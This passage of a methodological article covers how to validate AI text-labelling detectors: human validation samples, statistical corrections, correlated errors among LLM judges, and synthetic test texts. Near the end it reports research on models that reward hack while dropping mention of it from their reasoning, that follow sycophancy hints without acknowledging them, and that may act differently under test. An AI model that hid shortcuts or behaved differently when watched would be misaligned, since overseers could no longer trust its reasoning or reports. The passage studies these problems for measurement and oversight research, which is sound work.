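Yeste and Rosso tested corrections on differences between groups. Counting flags detected only 49% of the 126 language differences that were significant in the expert labels. Prediction-powered inference, applied separately to each language using about 58 labeled documents per language, or about 1,650 sentences, detected 86% of them. It also reduced the average error over all language comparisons from 1.29 to 0.94 points.

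Using only the human labels from those documents detected 74%, so adding the detector helped. The 86% came from adjusting the detector's probabilities to match observed frequencies and then averaging them. Applying the same correction to the detector's yes-or-no labels detected only 68%.

With fewer labels, the correction lost its advantage over counting. With about 22 labeled documents per language, it detected 60% of the clear differences, compared with 51% for counts, but its average error over all comparisons was about the same. With about 6, it was worse than counting. Where counts were already accurate, as in the comparison of manifestos with news, the correction did not improve the estimates.

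Another option for small samples, from Yeste and Rosso, is to use labeled data to measure how much the detector shrinks differences of the same kind, then divide the new differences by that factor. Even 25 labeled documents in total gave a usable estimate of the shrinkage between languages. The correction restored most of the average size of the differences, but it also magnified the noise in small ones, so the average error over all comparisons rose from 1.29 to 1.54 points. The factor doesn't carry over to other kinds of comparison. Using the language factor to correct differences between genres inflated them by almost half.

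### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 remedies on the hypotheses from their study of model and prompt choice. Three used only human labels and differed in how they selected the texts. The other 18 combined human labels with a language model's, with or without a statistical correction, and differed in how they selected the texts and the model. The number of human labels ranged from 25 to 1,000.

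Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a correction, left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model gave a rate of around 10%. One correction, *confidence-driven inference*, brought the rate down to the intended 5% with 100 human labels. It directs human labelers to texts the model is likely to get wrong, then adjusts for the unequal sampling. Design-based supervised learning also reduced false positives considerably.

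Correction increased the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Part of this increase comes from accounting for uncertainty more accurately. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of error-prone labels as exact, so its intervals are too narrow and many differences look significant, whether or not they are real. A small human sample can't reliably detect moderate differences. If a value appears in 20% of one group and 10% of the other, a test with 50 labels per group will miss the difference about 70% of the time. A non-significant result after correction is therefore weak evidence of no difference, and researchers should report the interval.

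With 1,000 labels, using the human labels alone gave the best balance between false and missed findings, with an overall risk of about 20%. The sampling method mattered much less than how researchers used the labels. When researchers had very few human labels, adding a strong model's labels lowered the overall risk.

The success of human labels alone partly reflects the size of the datasets. Many contained fewer than 2,000 texts, and the test allowed people to label up to 70% of them. A sample that large would nearly reproduce the full human-labeled result that served as the truth, so the remaining texts could add little. A good detector can contribute much more in a corpus of a million texts. The finding that uncorrected mixtures produce many false positives doesn't depend on the size of the datasets.

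### The case for requiring human labels

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue in *Large Language Models* that economists who use a language model to measure concepts in text must collect a *validation sample*, a random sample of texts with trusted labels. They start by asking researchers how they would label the texts if time and money were unlimited. The usual answer is that an expert would read each one carefully. The study's target is then the result this procedure would give for the whole corpus, and the model is a cheap substitute for the expert reading.

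High accuracy limits how much a model's labels can bias a comparison of two groups, but doesn't rule out bias. Ludwig and colleagues prove that uncorrected model labels are safe for every possible question only if they match the trusted labels on every text. They add that benchmark scores can't show that a model meets this condition, because models often succeed at one task and fail at a very similar one.

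To show that this matters in practice, they had five OpenAI models, with nine prompts each, judge whether financial headlines from 2019 were good or bad news for the company. The estimated relationship between these labels and the company's stock returns varied in size and even in sign, depending on the model and the prompt.

Their remedy for regressions follows the same logic as prediction-powered inference. The analyst runs the regression on the model's labels, runs it again on the model's errors in the validation sample, and subtracts the second result from the first. They tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which trained annotators had sorted by topic. In each simulation, they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased, and their confidence intervals had about the right coverage. Results were similar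 with as few as 125 labels. In every combination of topic, sponsor characteristic, model and prompt, the corrected estimate had a smaller average error than the estimate from the 250 human labels alone.

Corrections did much better here than in the study by Baumann and colleagues. The conditions were favorable, since there were 19 unlabeled bills for every labeled one and a bill's topic is usually easier to recognize than, say, a political ideology. The two studies also measured different things, and a correction can reduce the average error while still leaving many differences short of statistical significance.

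Ludwig and colleagues also argue that correction leaves researchers with less to gain from searching for a convenient prompt, because all corrected configurations estimate the same quantity. The corrected estimates still differ by chance, however, so someone could report the most favorable one.

They also consider two ways to avoid human labels. One is to build a statistical model of the errors, for example by assuming that different prompts or models err independently. They reject this because prompts to the same model share its weaknesses, and different models learn from much of the same data. The other is to define the concept as whatever a particular model outputs for a particular prompt. This makes the labels correct by definition, but the study is then about the model's output, and a new model may give a different answer.

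The argument that accuracy can't guarantee a valid comparison is sound, but its proof is about a guarantee for every possible question. A single finding can be credible with less evidence if only an implausibly large gap in false positive rates could explain it. For rare values, a small gap is often enough to explain a finding, so the case for requiring human labels is very strong.

The argument also depends on a trustworthy labeling procedure, which is often the hardest requirement to meet for values. The annotators of Yeste and Rosso's corpus had an agreement of only 0.49 (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa) before curators reviewed their labels. Because a separate team labeled each language, part of the improvement from 49% to 86% may come from learning each team's habits. A correction estimates the difference that a particular set of readers would have reported. Collecting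 more labels from those readers makes the estimate more precise, but finding out how much it depends on the choice of readers requires labels from other people.

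## What agreement between detectors shows

Human labels are slow to collect, so researchers often look for cheaper support by running several detectors on the same texts. If three language models all find more appeals to tradition in posts by twenty-year-olds than in posts by seventy-year-olds, the finding seems much safer than if only one model does. The argument goes like this:

1. Several detectors report the pattern.
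2. If the pattern were an artifact of their errors, they would be unlikely to agree on it.
3. So the pattern is probably real.

The first premise is easy to check, but the second is true only if the detectors' errors are largely independent. Even then, agreement shows only that the labels are right. Every detector would have processed the same duplicated pager messages, so their agreement couldn't have ruled out a corpus artifact.

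### Why the errors must be independent

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher Wimsatt (1981) called a result robust if several independent methods reach it. If *m* methods each fail with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, they all fail with probability *p*ᵐ.

If five detectors each have a 20% chance of producing a particular false pattern and their errors are independent, the chance that all five produce it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If a single flaw shared by all the detectors causes the pattern, the chance that they all produce it is 20%, and adding more detectors with the same flaw doesn't lower it.

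Even a 2% chance that all five detectors share a flaw that produces the pattern makes the probability of false agreement at least 2%, more than sixty times what it would be if their errors were independent. Wimsatt called the result of wrongly assuming independence "illusory robustness".

### What makes a second method useful

Psychologists faced the same problem in personality testing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes reliability, the agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, the agreement between very different ways. By this standard, agreement between two prompts to the same model is close to reliability, and agreement between a model and a human reader is closer to validity.

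Campbell and Fiske argued that every test score reflects the method as well as the trait. In one study they reviewed, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The children were probably rating their general impression of a classmate.

Detecting this required comparing two traits as well as two methods, and the same applies to values. If a panel of detectors finds more appeals to tradition in younger people's posts, the researcher should check whether it also finds more appeals to other values. If it finds more of almost all of them, the detectors probably share a tendency to flag those posts.

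In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) doubts that scientists can easily tell whether their methods are independent. For example, they often calibrate a new technique against an old one, so the two may share mistakes. A classifier trained on a language model's labels may likewise share the model's mistakes. Stegenga and Menon add in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that methods can rely on different materials and theories without being statistically independent.

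Stegenga's main objection is that different methods usually disagree, and that the argument from agreement gives no guidance when they do. For example, clinicians who had cared for influenza patients concluded that the virus spreads by close contact, while mathematical models suggested that it also travels through the air. This objection limits how often researchers can use the argument, but doesn't weaken it when the methods agree.

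Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks that independence is the wrong requirement. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains from one plant moving in water. Brown first suspected that the grains' unusual shape caused the movement, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then tried powdered minerals, which also moved, and this ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments were not independent, since a fault in the way Brown suspended the particles could have misled him in all of them. Each was useful because it tested a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not ruled out.

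Suppose the rival explanation for the finding about tradition is that language models treat ironic uses of "traditional" as sincere. A word list works very differently from a language model, but it can't test this because it counts the word either way, whereas a reader who recognizes the irony can. If the rival explanation is instead that the models flag any post about a wedding, a word list without wedding terms is a good test.

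Schupbach's criterion fits the odds form of Bayes' rule. A new detector's agreement favors a real difference only to the extent that agreement would be less likely if the rival explanation were true.

### How many independent detectors a panel is worth

Researchers can measure how much a panel's errors overlap if they have reference labels for some of the texts. They give each detector a 1 for each of these texts it labels wrongly and a 0 for each it labels correctly, then calculate the correlation between each pair of detectors' scores. The average of these correlations is ρ.

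If the errors of *k* detectors are independent, averaging their scores divides the variance by *k*. If the errors are correlated, it divides the variance by a smaller number, the *effective number of detectors*:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The survey statistician Leslie Kish developed this kind of formula for samples in which people's answers resemble each other. With ρ = 0, *k* detectors count as *k* independent detectors, and with ρ = 1, they count as one. Nine judges with ρ = 0.391 count as 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

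Suppose each vote alone would multiply the odds that a label is right by 4. Nine independent votes would multiply the odds by 4⁹ = 262,144, but 2.18 votes would multiply them by only about 20. This use of the formula is a heuristic, because the formula describes the variance of an average and the odds need not follow it.

The effective number also does not measure accuracy. Nine detectors that labeled texts by coin flip would have uncorrelated errors and an effective number of nine, but their labels would contain no information about the texts.

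### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

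Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But the overlap also depended on the models. On the first leaderboard, agreement on errors was about 2 points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no direct connection between them.

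*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) studied nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, the figure used above. At their average error rate of 32%, this means that when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 59% of the time.

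All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected for a majority of independent judges. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges, the two models came from different developers, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60). Rewording the prompt barely changed the effective number of independent judges, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

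This panel also allows a rough check of the odds heuristic. Each judge was right about 68% of the time, so it was about four times as likely to choose the right answer as a particular wrong one. With three equally likely answers, the odds start at 1 to 2. The heuristic then gives odds of about 10 to 1 that a unanimous verdict is right, while assuming independent votes gives 131,000 to 1. The judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, which is exactly 10 to 1. The match is this close partly by luck, since the three answers weren't equally common, but the prediction that assumes independence is too high by a factor of more than ten thousand.

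Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison favors people because the same pool of annotators supplied the reference labels, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are still not independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) first tested ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompts each. The judges picked the better of two answers in 1,133 cases where the right choice was known. Their average error correlation was 0.206, which made the ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Three leading models from different developers (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time on a subset of these cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the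 three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges.

Treating every vote as a separate observation can make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 cases from one part of the benchmark and tested whether the ten small judges preferred the better answers. In 28% of the draws, the result was statistically significant when the test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but not when it treated each case as one observation.

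Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. Part of this gain comes from the small models' inaccuracy. Their errors correlated only 0.07 with those of the leading models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. At these error rates, a small model would have been right on roughly 57% of the cases that a leading model got wrong, which is little better than chance. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

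### A different kind of judge with the same errors

Judges that work differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing Jev, a "decision model", with three language models that reason before answering. Jev gives a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. All four judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a grading criterion, taken from seven benchmarks with human ratings.

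Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets that used rating scales. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts on these texts (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. This baseline therefore accounts for a general tendency to rate texts too low.

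Some of these errors may be defensible judgments. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on texts where the raters disagreed. Choosing the most confident errors also selects for high overlap. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the expected rate by 19 to 34 points on six sets and by 9 on the seventh.

A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, was a partial exception. The language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors, compared with 47.9% expected. But on a set of essays by language learners, they repeated no more of its errors than expected, and one version of the Decider matched the human ratings about as often as the raters matched each other. Although the Decider was a different kind of detector, it had some training in common with the others, because its developers had fine-tuned an existing language model, partly on texts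 labeled by a model related to one of the judges.

### Errors that favor the same group

These studies mostly count errors on single texts. A false group difference requires errors that fall more often on one group, which is a separate matter. Consider two invented panels of five detectors that compare two large groups in which no text expresses the value:

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
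| False positive rate in group A | 5% | 8% |
| False positive rate in group B | 5% | 3% |
| Texts wrongly flagged within each group | The same for all five | Independent for each detector |
| Error correlation | 1 | 0.01 |
| Effective number of detectors | 1 | 4.8 |
| Difference each detector reports | None | 5 points |

The first panel is no more accurate than one detector on a single text, but it is accurate about the groups. The detectors in the second panel look almost perfectly independent, yet all five show the same false 5-point difference between the groups. Averaging their scores removes only the errors that differ between detectors, so the false difference remains.

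For a group difference, a researcher therefore needs human labels from both groups to check whether the detectors' *measured differences* are wrong in the same direction. Baumann and colleagues' likelihood ratios give a rough estimate of how much agreement strengthens the evidence. The ratio was about 2.6 for GPT-4o alone, so seven models of that quality with independent errors would multiply the odds of a real difference by 2.6⁷, or about 800. The actual ratio for agreement among the seven best models was about 7, roughly the same as for two such independent models.

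Errors that favor a group don't always mislead a whole panel. Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the answer key for grading other models. Some of these judges inflated the scores of models from their own developer. A panel with judges from several developers could expose this bias, because each would favor different models. But every judge also tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A panel of strong judges would therefore agree on inflated scores for weaker models.

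An error in the same direction on every text can be harmless. Jev and the three language models gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven sets with scales. If they rated two groups of texts half a point too low, the difference between the groups would not change. On the learner essays, however, people put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of these judges put more than about 4% there. Judges that rarely use the top of a scale will understate the difference between a group of good essays and a group of excellent ones.

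### Which detectors to add

The most useful extra detectors have different training, receive different inputs or use a different method, and they can test a specific rival explanation:

| Extra detector | Error it could expose | Error it would probably repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Another prompt for the same model | A misreading caused by the wording of the prompt | One the model makes under any wording |
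| A leading model from another developer | A quirk of one developer's model | One that strong models share |
| The same model with names, dates and sources removed | A label based on who wrote the text | A misreading of the text itself |
| A word list | A label based on topic or tone without the listed words | Counting an ironic or ambiguous word |
| People who know the community that wrote the texts | Misread irony, slang or dialect | A misunderstanding that the readers share |

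The third option shows why overall similarity is a poor guide. A model that sees the same posts without the authors' names will make mostly the same errors, so it adds little to the effective number. But if the difference between groups disappears when the names are removed, the names probably caused it.

Word lists are much less accurate than good language models for many values and often miss real differences, so a word list's disagreement is weak evidence against a finding. Its agreement can still be useful, because anyone can look up which words produced the result and read them in context, as Pury did with "critical".

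Human labelers are the most valuable addition when a finding might come from all the models misunderstanding the texts. Human errors overlap too, but people's training and methods differ from those of any model, and people can explain a label that looks wrong. If four leading models agree on a surprising difference, a few hundred blind human labels for texts from each group will usually provide more evidence than a fifth model.

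## When detectors measure different things

When two detectors disagree, one may be mistaken, or both may be right because they measure different constructs. Only a mistake can produce an artifact in the strict sense.

The sentence "Our brave soldiers defended the border" can correctly receive different labels under different coding rules. The label is security if the rule counts any text about protecting a country as security, and tradition if the rule treats honoring the armed forces as part of a nation's heritage. A rule that does both gives both labels. A stricter rule, which requires a text to present a goal as worth pursuing, may give neither, because the sentence reports an event and praises the people involved.

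The rule for what counts as expressing a value can determine whether a study finds a difference between groups. Suppose 12% of posts in group A and 5% in group B mention protecting the country, but only 4% in each group argue that people should care about it. A perfect detector of mentions would show a difference of 7 points, and a perfect detector of appeals would show none. The 7 points become an artifact if the researcher defines security as an appeal but uses the detector of mentions to claim that group A appeals to security more often. Researchers can count a detector's errors only after they state the rule, and under this one the detector has a false positive rate of 8.3% in group A and 1.0% in group B.

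A language model may also apply a different rule from the one in its prompt. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, tested nine models on five datasets of toxic, hateful or offensive messages, each with its own definition of what counts. "You are awful at this" may count as toxic under a rule for online games but not as hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group. The researchers asked each model to explain the concept in its own words and compared the explanation with the dataset's definition. Models labeled messages more accurately when their explanations were close to the definition.

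Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial mistakes, and rarely those made with high confidence. Some of the remaining "mistakes" may be errors in the reference labels, so this figure doesn't show how often the models failed to apply a definition. The models did flag fewer messages under narrow definitions and more under broad ones. But they were about as confident when the definition was wrong for the task as when it was right, so a model's confidence is poor evidence that it is measuring the intended construct.

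### Three rates for the same reasoning

A clear case comes from research on *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, studied how often this text acknowledges a hint that changed the model's answer. Twelve models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint could be a professor's opinion, for example, or an answer key in the question's metadata. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer, and three detectors judged its reasoning:

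| Detector | How it works | Cases counted as acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | Searches for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Combined | Adds a vote by three language models when no pattern matches | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The combined detector and Sonnet differed most on sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with someone's stated opinion. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, only the combined detector found an acknowledgment, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did. Cohen's kappa between the two detectors was 0.06. Sycophancy hints make up a fifth of all cases but account for two-thirds of their overall gap.

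Young attributes the gap to the difference between *mention* and *dependence*. In a typical disputed case, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyzes the problem, and writes that it also arrives at B. The combined detector counts this case because the suggestion is mentioned, but Sonnet doesn't because the text presents the model's own analysis as the reason for the answer.

The choice of detector also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the combined detector, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). Qwen is therefore 27 points ahead of OLMo under the combined detector and 13 points behind it under Sonnet. Part of the change may come from the mix of hints, because each model is scored only on cases where a hint worked on it. A fairer ranking would compare the models on one type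 of hint at a time.

The choice of detector can also reverse conclusions about the hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same cases, uses Sonnet's figures and reports that models acknowledge consistency hints (which refer to the model's own earlier answer) and sycophancy hints least often, at 35.5% and 53.9%. In the combined detector's results, models acknowledge sycophancy hints more often than any other type, at 97.3%.

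### Which disagreements are errors

The kappa of 0.06 between the two detectors mainly reflects their different acceptance rates, so it is not good evidence that they sort the texts almost at random. The combined detector accepted 97.3% of the sycophancy cases and Sonnet accepted 53.9%. With rates that far apart, kappa could not have been higher than 0.064, even if the combined detector had accepted every case that Sonnet accepted.

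If Young's explanation is right, the cases Sonnet accepts should fall within those the combined detector accepts, because a text that gives the hint as a reason must also mention it. For sycophancy hints, 1,095 of the 1,097 cases Sonnet accepts do. If the two detectors' verdicts were unrelated, about 30 would have fallen outside instead of 2.

The other hint types fit Young's account of the two constructs less well. In 722 cases, including the 2 sycophancy cases, Sonnet found that the hint served as a reason and the combined detector found no acknowledgment. These are 26% of the 2,768 disagreements. If Young's account is right, each contains at least one error, because either the text gives the hint as a reason and the combined detector missed it, or the text doesn't and Sonnet was wrong.

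In one example, a model writes that answer D fits "the expected format", and Sonnet classifies this as a reference to the hint in the metadata. Young considers both verdicts defensible, but they can both be defensible only if the detectors' rules also differ on whether an implied reference counts. The three voting models may have missed some mentions simply because they received at most 4,000 characters of each reasoning text and the mention was cut off.

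The 2,046 disagreements in the expected direction may contain errors as well. Young has no human labels to identify them, and acknowledges this. Blind readers could label a sample of these cases by answering two separate questions:

| Does the text mention the hint? | Does it give the hint as a reason? | Why only the combined detector accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Both detectors are right under their own rules |
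| Yes | Yes | Sonnet made an error |
| No | No | The combined detector made an error |

A sample of a few hundred cases would be enough to test Young's explanation. If nearly all of them fell in the top row, the explanation would be well supported.

Young's tables also leave it unclear how close the combined detector is to a pure detector of mentions, because they give two figures that can't both be right for the same cases. The voting models added 8 points to what the word patterns found according to the overall rates, but less than 1 point according to the rates by hint type.

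Young recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. A range is better than a single figure, but it can look like an imprecise measurement of one quantity. To the extent that the detectors apply different rules, the two ends are separate quantities, and a reader may need only one. A mention of the hint may be enough for someone checking reasoning for signs of outside influence, but someone who wants to know whether a model explains its answers honestly needs the stricter measure, since the hint probably did change the answer in nearly all of these cases.

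### When people disagree

Human labels can settle a disagreement between detectors only if the people labeling agree with each other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) distinguish three possible reasons why a model's label differs from a person's: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the text and the coding rule allow more than one reading. Comparing the model's labels with a single set of human labels can't show which reason applies.

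Researchers often summarize disagreement among people with *Krippendorff's alpha*:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa but also works with more than two annotators. The annotators of the manifestos and news articles in Yeste and Rosso's study had an alpha of 0.49, which means they disagreed about half as often as they would have if their labels had been shuffled at random. This moderate agreement has several possible causes.

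When nearly all the right answers are "no", a few disagreements lower alpha a lot. In one of the 14 political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, pairs of coders agreed on 90% of the texts, but alpha was only 0.37.

Haste and the design of the task can also affect the labels. For an earlier ValueEval dataset, described in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers label each of 9,324 arguments for 54 values. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), which reuses part of that dataset, annotators spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on an argument, or about three seconds per value. They also had to choose one to five values, so an argument that appealed to no value would still have received a label, and annotators could not have answered "neither" for the sentence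 about the soldiers.

The remaining cause is ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues, who are doctoral students in political science, labeled 100 texts for each of their 14 tasks and gave the same instructions to 13 language models. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed most, the models matched a given coder on about 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed with each other, and on 66% where they disagreed. The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided the coders.

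Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or rules. But a difficult text with one right answer would produce the same pattern. For example, half of readers may miss a joke, and the language models may miss it too.

Their experiment with a clearer coding rule is stronger evidence. For the task with an alpha of about 0.27, they wrote more precise definitions and explained how to handle mixed cases. When the three coders relabeled the same texts, alpha rose to 0.64. Some of this rise may come from practice, since the coders had seen the texts before. But agreement with the coders also rose for most of the recent models, which had no memory of the first round, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. This was only one task, and two of the weakest models did worse with the longer instructions.

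A rule can increase agreement by replacing a concept with something easier to spot, so a higher alpha doesn't always mean a better measure. Two people who mark every message containing "critical" as angry will agree perfectly, even if some of the messages aren't angry. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a mechanical rule is easy to repeat but usually loses part of what the researcher wanted to measure.

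Some texts will remain ambiguous under any sensible rule. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds. The analyst calculates the prevalence once with every ambiguous text counted as "no" and once with every ambiguous text counted as "yes":

| | Clearly express the value | Ambiguous | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 6% | 10% to 16% |
| Group B | 5% | 4% | 5% to 9% |

In this invented example, group A leads by at least 1 percentage point (10 − 9) and at most 11 (16 − 5), so it is ahead no matter how the ambiguous texts are read. If 6% of group B's texts were ambiguous, its prevalence could be as high as 11%, above group A's minimum of 10%, and group B might be ahead.

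These extremes assume that all of one group's ambiguous texts get one label and all of the other group's get the opposite label. A single consistent rule can produce this result if the texts are ambiguous for different reasons in each group. If group A's ambiguous texts are ironic and group B's are quotations, a rule that includes irony and excludes quotations gives the largest possible difference. The bounds also assume that the labels on the clear texts are right, so they don't replace a check for detector errors. Using disagreement among models to find the ambiguous texts reduces the reading needed, but models with shared errors may all give the same label to a text that people would dispute.

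### Whose reading counts

Much of the disagreement about values may come from the readers. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values, after completing a training exercise and passing a short test. For a post about invisible disabilities, all raters saw a strong concern for all people and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble when judging others.

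Across 5,211 posts, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings was 0.201, where 1 would mean they ranked the 19 values in the same order. This understates agreement. If two people each see a single value in a post and choose different ones, the correlation is slightly negative, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If both see no values, the correlation is undefined, and the analysis leaves the pair out.

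Some of the disagreement reflected people's own values rather than carelessness. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. Both kinds of security were among the eight, so two careful readers may disagree about the soldiers because one cares more about security.

Epstein and colleagues take a *perspectivist* view, which treats variation among readers as part of what a study should measure and holds that a majority vote discards information. They built a detector that predicts how a particular person would rate a post, using that person's answers to 25 calibration questions. Its predictions correlated with people's own ratings at 0.334, compared with 0.294 for a model trained on the consensus of many raters and 0.165 for GPT-4o without such training. So most of the improvement over GPT-4o came from learning a reading that many people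 share, and a smaller part came from adapting to the individual.

A statement about prevalence needs a stated rule for combining readers' judgments. Suppose 4 in 10 readers see humility in each of 100 posts. The prevalence of humility is 0% if a post counts when most readers see the value, 100% if it counts when any reader does, and 40% if the measure is the average share of readers who see it. All three figures come from the same judgments, so a report that "40% of posts express humility" is incomplete without the rule.

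The two positions are compatible. A perspectivist can define prevalence as the average share of readers who see a value in a post, say who the readers were, and report how much their readings varied. A majority vote is also legitimate if the claim is about what most readers would see. It is harder to justify reporting one figure as what the posts express without mentioning a large minority who read them differently.

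When a study compares groups of authors, a difference between readers can look like a difference between texts. If young people label young authors' posts and older people label older authors' posts, a gap between the groups may reflect what each set of readers tends to notice. Readers from the authors' own communities are still useful because they recognize slang and irony, so the best design has both sets of readers label posts from both groups. If both sets of labels show the gap, the choice of readers probably didn't create it, but if only one does, the researcher should report both results.

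### When text and behavior diverge

A text may be a poor guide to behavior even when all readers agree on what it expresses. One example is a training run at Google that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked for *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only about 10%.

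Discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

A researcher who had only the model's reasoning might have reported that it was taking fewer shortcuts. People who relabeled the texts would have correctly confirmed that the model discussed shortcuts less. The mistake would have been to infer that it also took fewer, and only a check of the solutions could reveal it.

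A detector's result also depends on which part of a model's output it reads. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgment of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A study of what users are told would therefore report a much lower rate than a study of the same models' reasoning. Models may also write differently when a prompt resembles a test than they do in ordinary use, and researchers cannot find that difference by relabeling the test texts.

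## Test texts with known answers

Careful readers often disagree about how to label a text. A researcher can also write or alter a text so that its right label is known before any detector processes it. Such a text is a *synthetic control*. (This is unrelated to the *synthetic control method* in econometrics, which estimates a policy's effect by comparing the affected region with a weighted mix of unaffected ones.) For some purposes, the researcher only needs to know that two texts should get the same label, not which label is right.

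### Four kinds of control

| Kind | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the value planted in it | A post urging readers to keep up the Sunday dinners their grandparents started | True positive rate for tradition |
| Text without the value | A review that complains how slowly a "traditional" pizza oven heats up | False positive rate for tradition |
| Matched pair | The same complaint about a late bus, signed with two different names | Effect of the name on the label |
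| Graded series | Five posts about door locks, from a passing mention to a plea for safety | The weakest appeal to security that the detector finds |

Texts without the value are most useful when they contain features that might fool the detector. Running a single reboot notice through LIWC before the pager study would have exposed the problem with "critical". If a detector flags none of 300 such texts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on its false positive rate, but only for texts of that kind.

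A graded series can show that a detector has different thresholds for different groups. Suppose someone writes the five posts about door locks in English and in Spanish, and the detector flags the Spanish ones from the second step but the English ones only from the fourth. Spanish posts will then seem to appeal to security more often, even if people writing in the two languages make equally strong appeals.

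Matched pairs isolate one feature, such as the language, the dialect or the author's name. Törnberg's messages in two dialects were such pairs, and Anthropic used translated conversations for a similar purpose when measuring the values its model Claude expresses.

### The arithmetic of matched pairs

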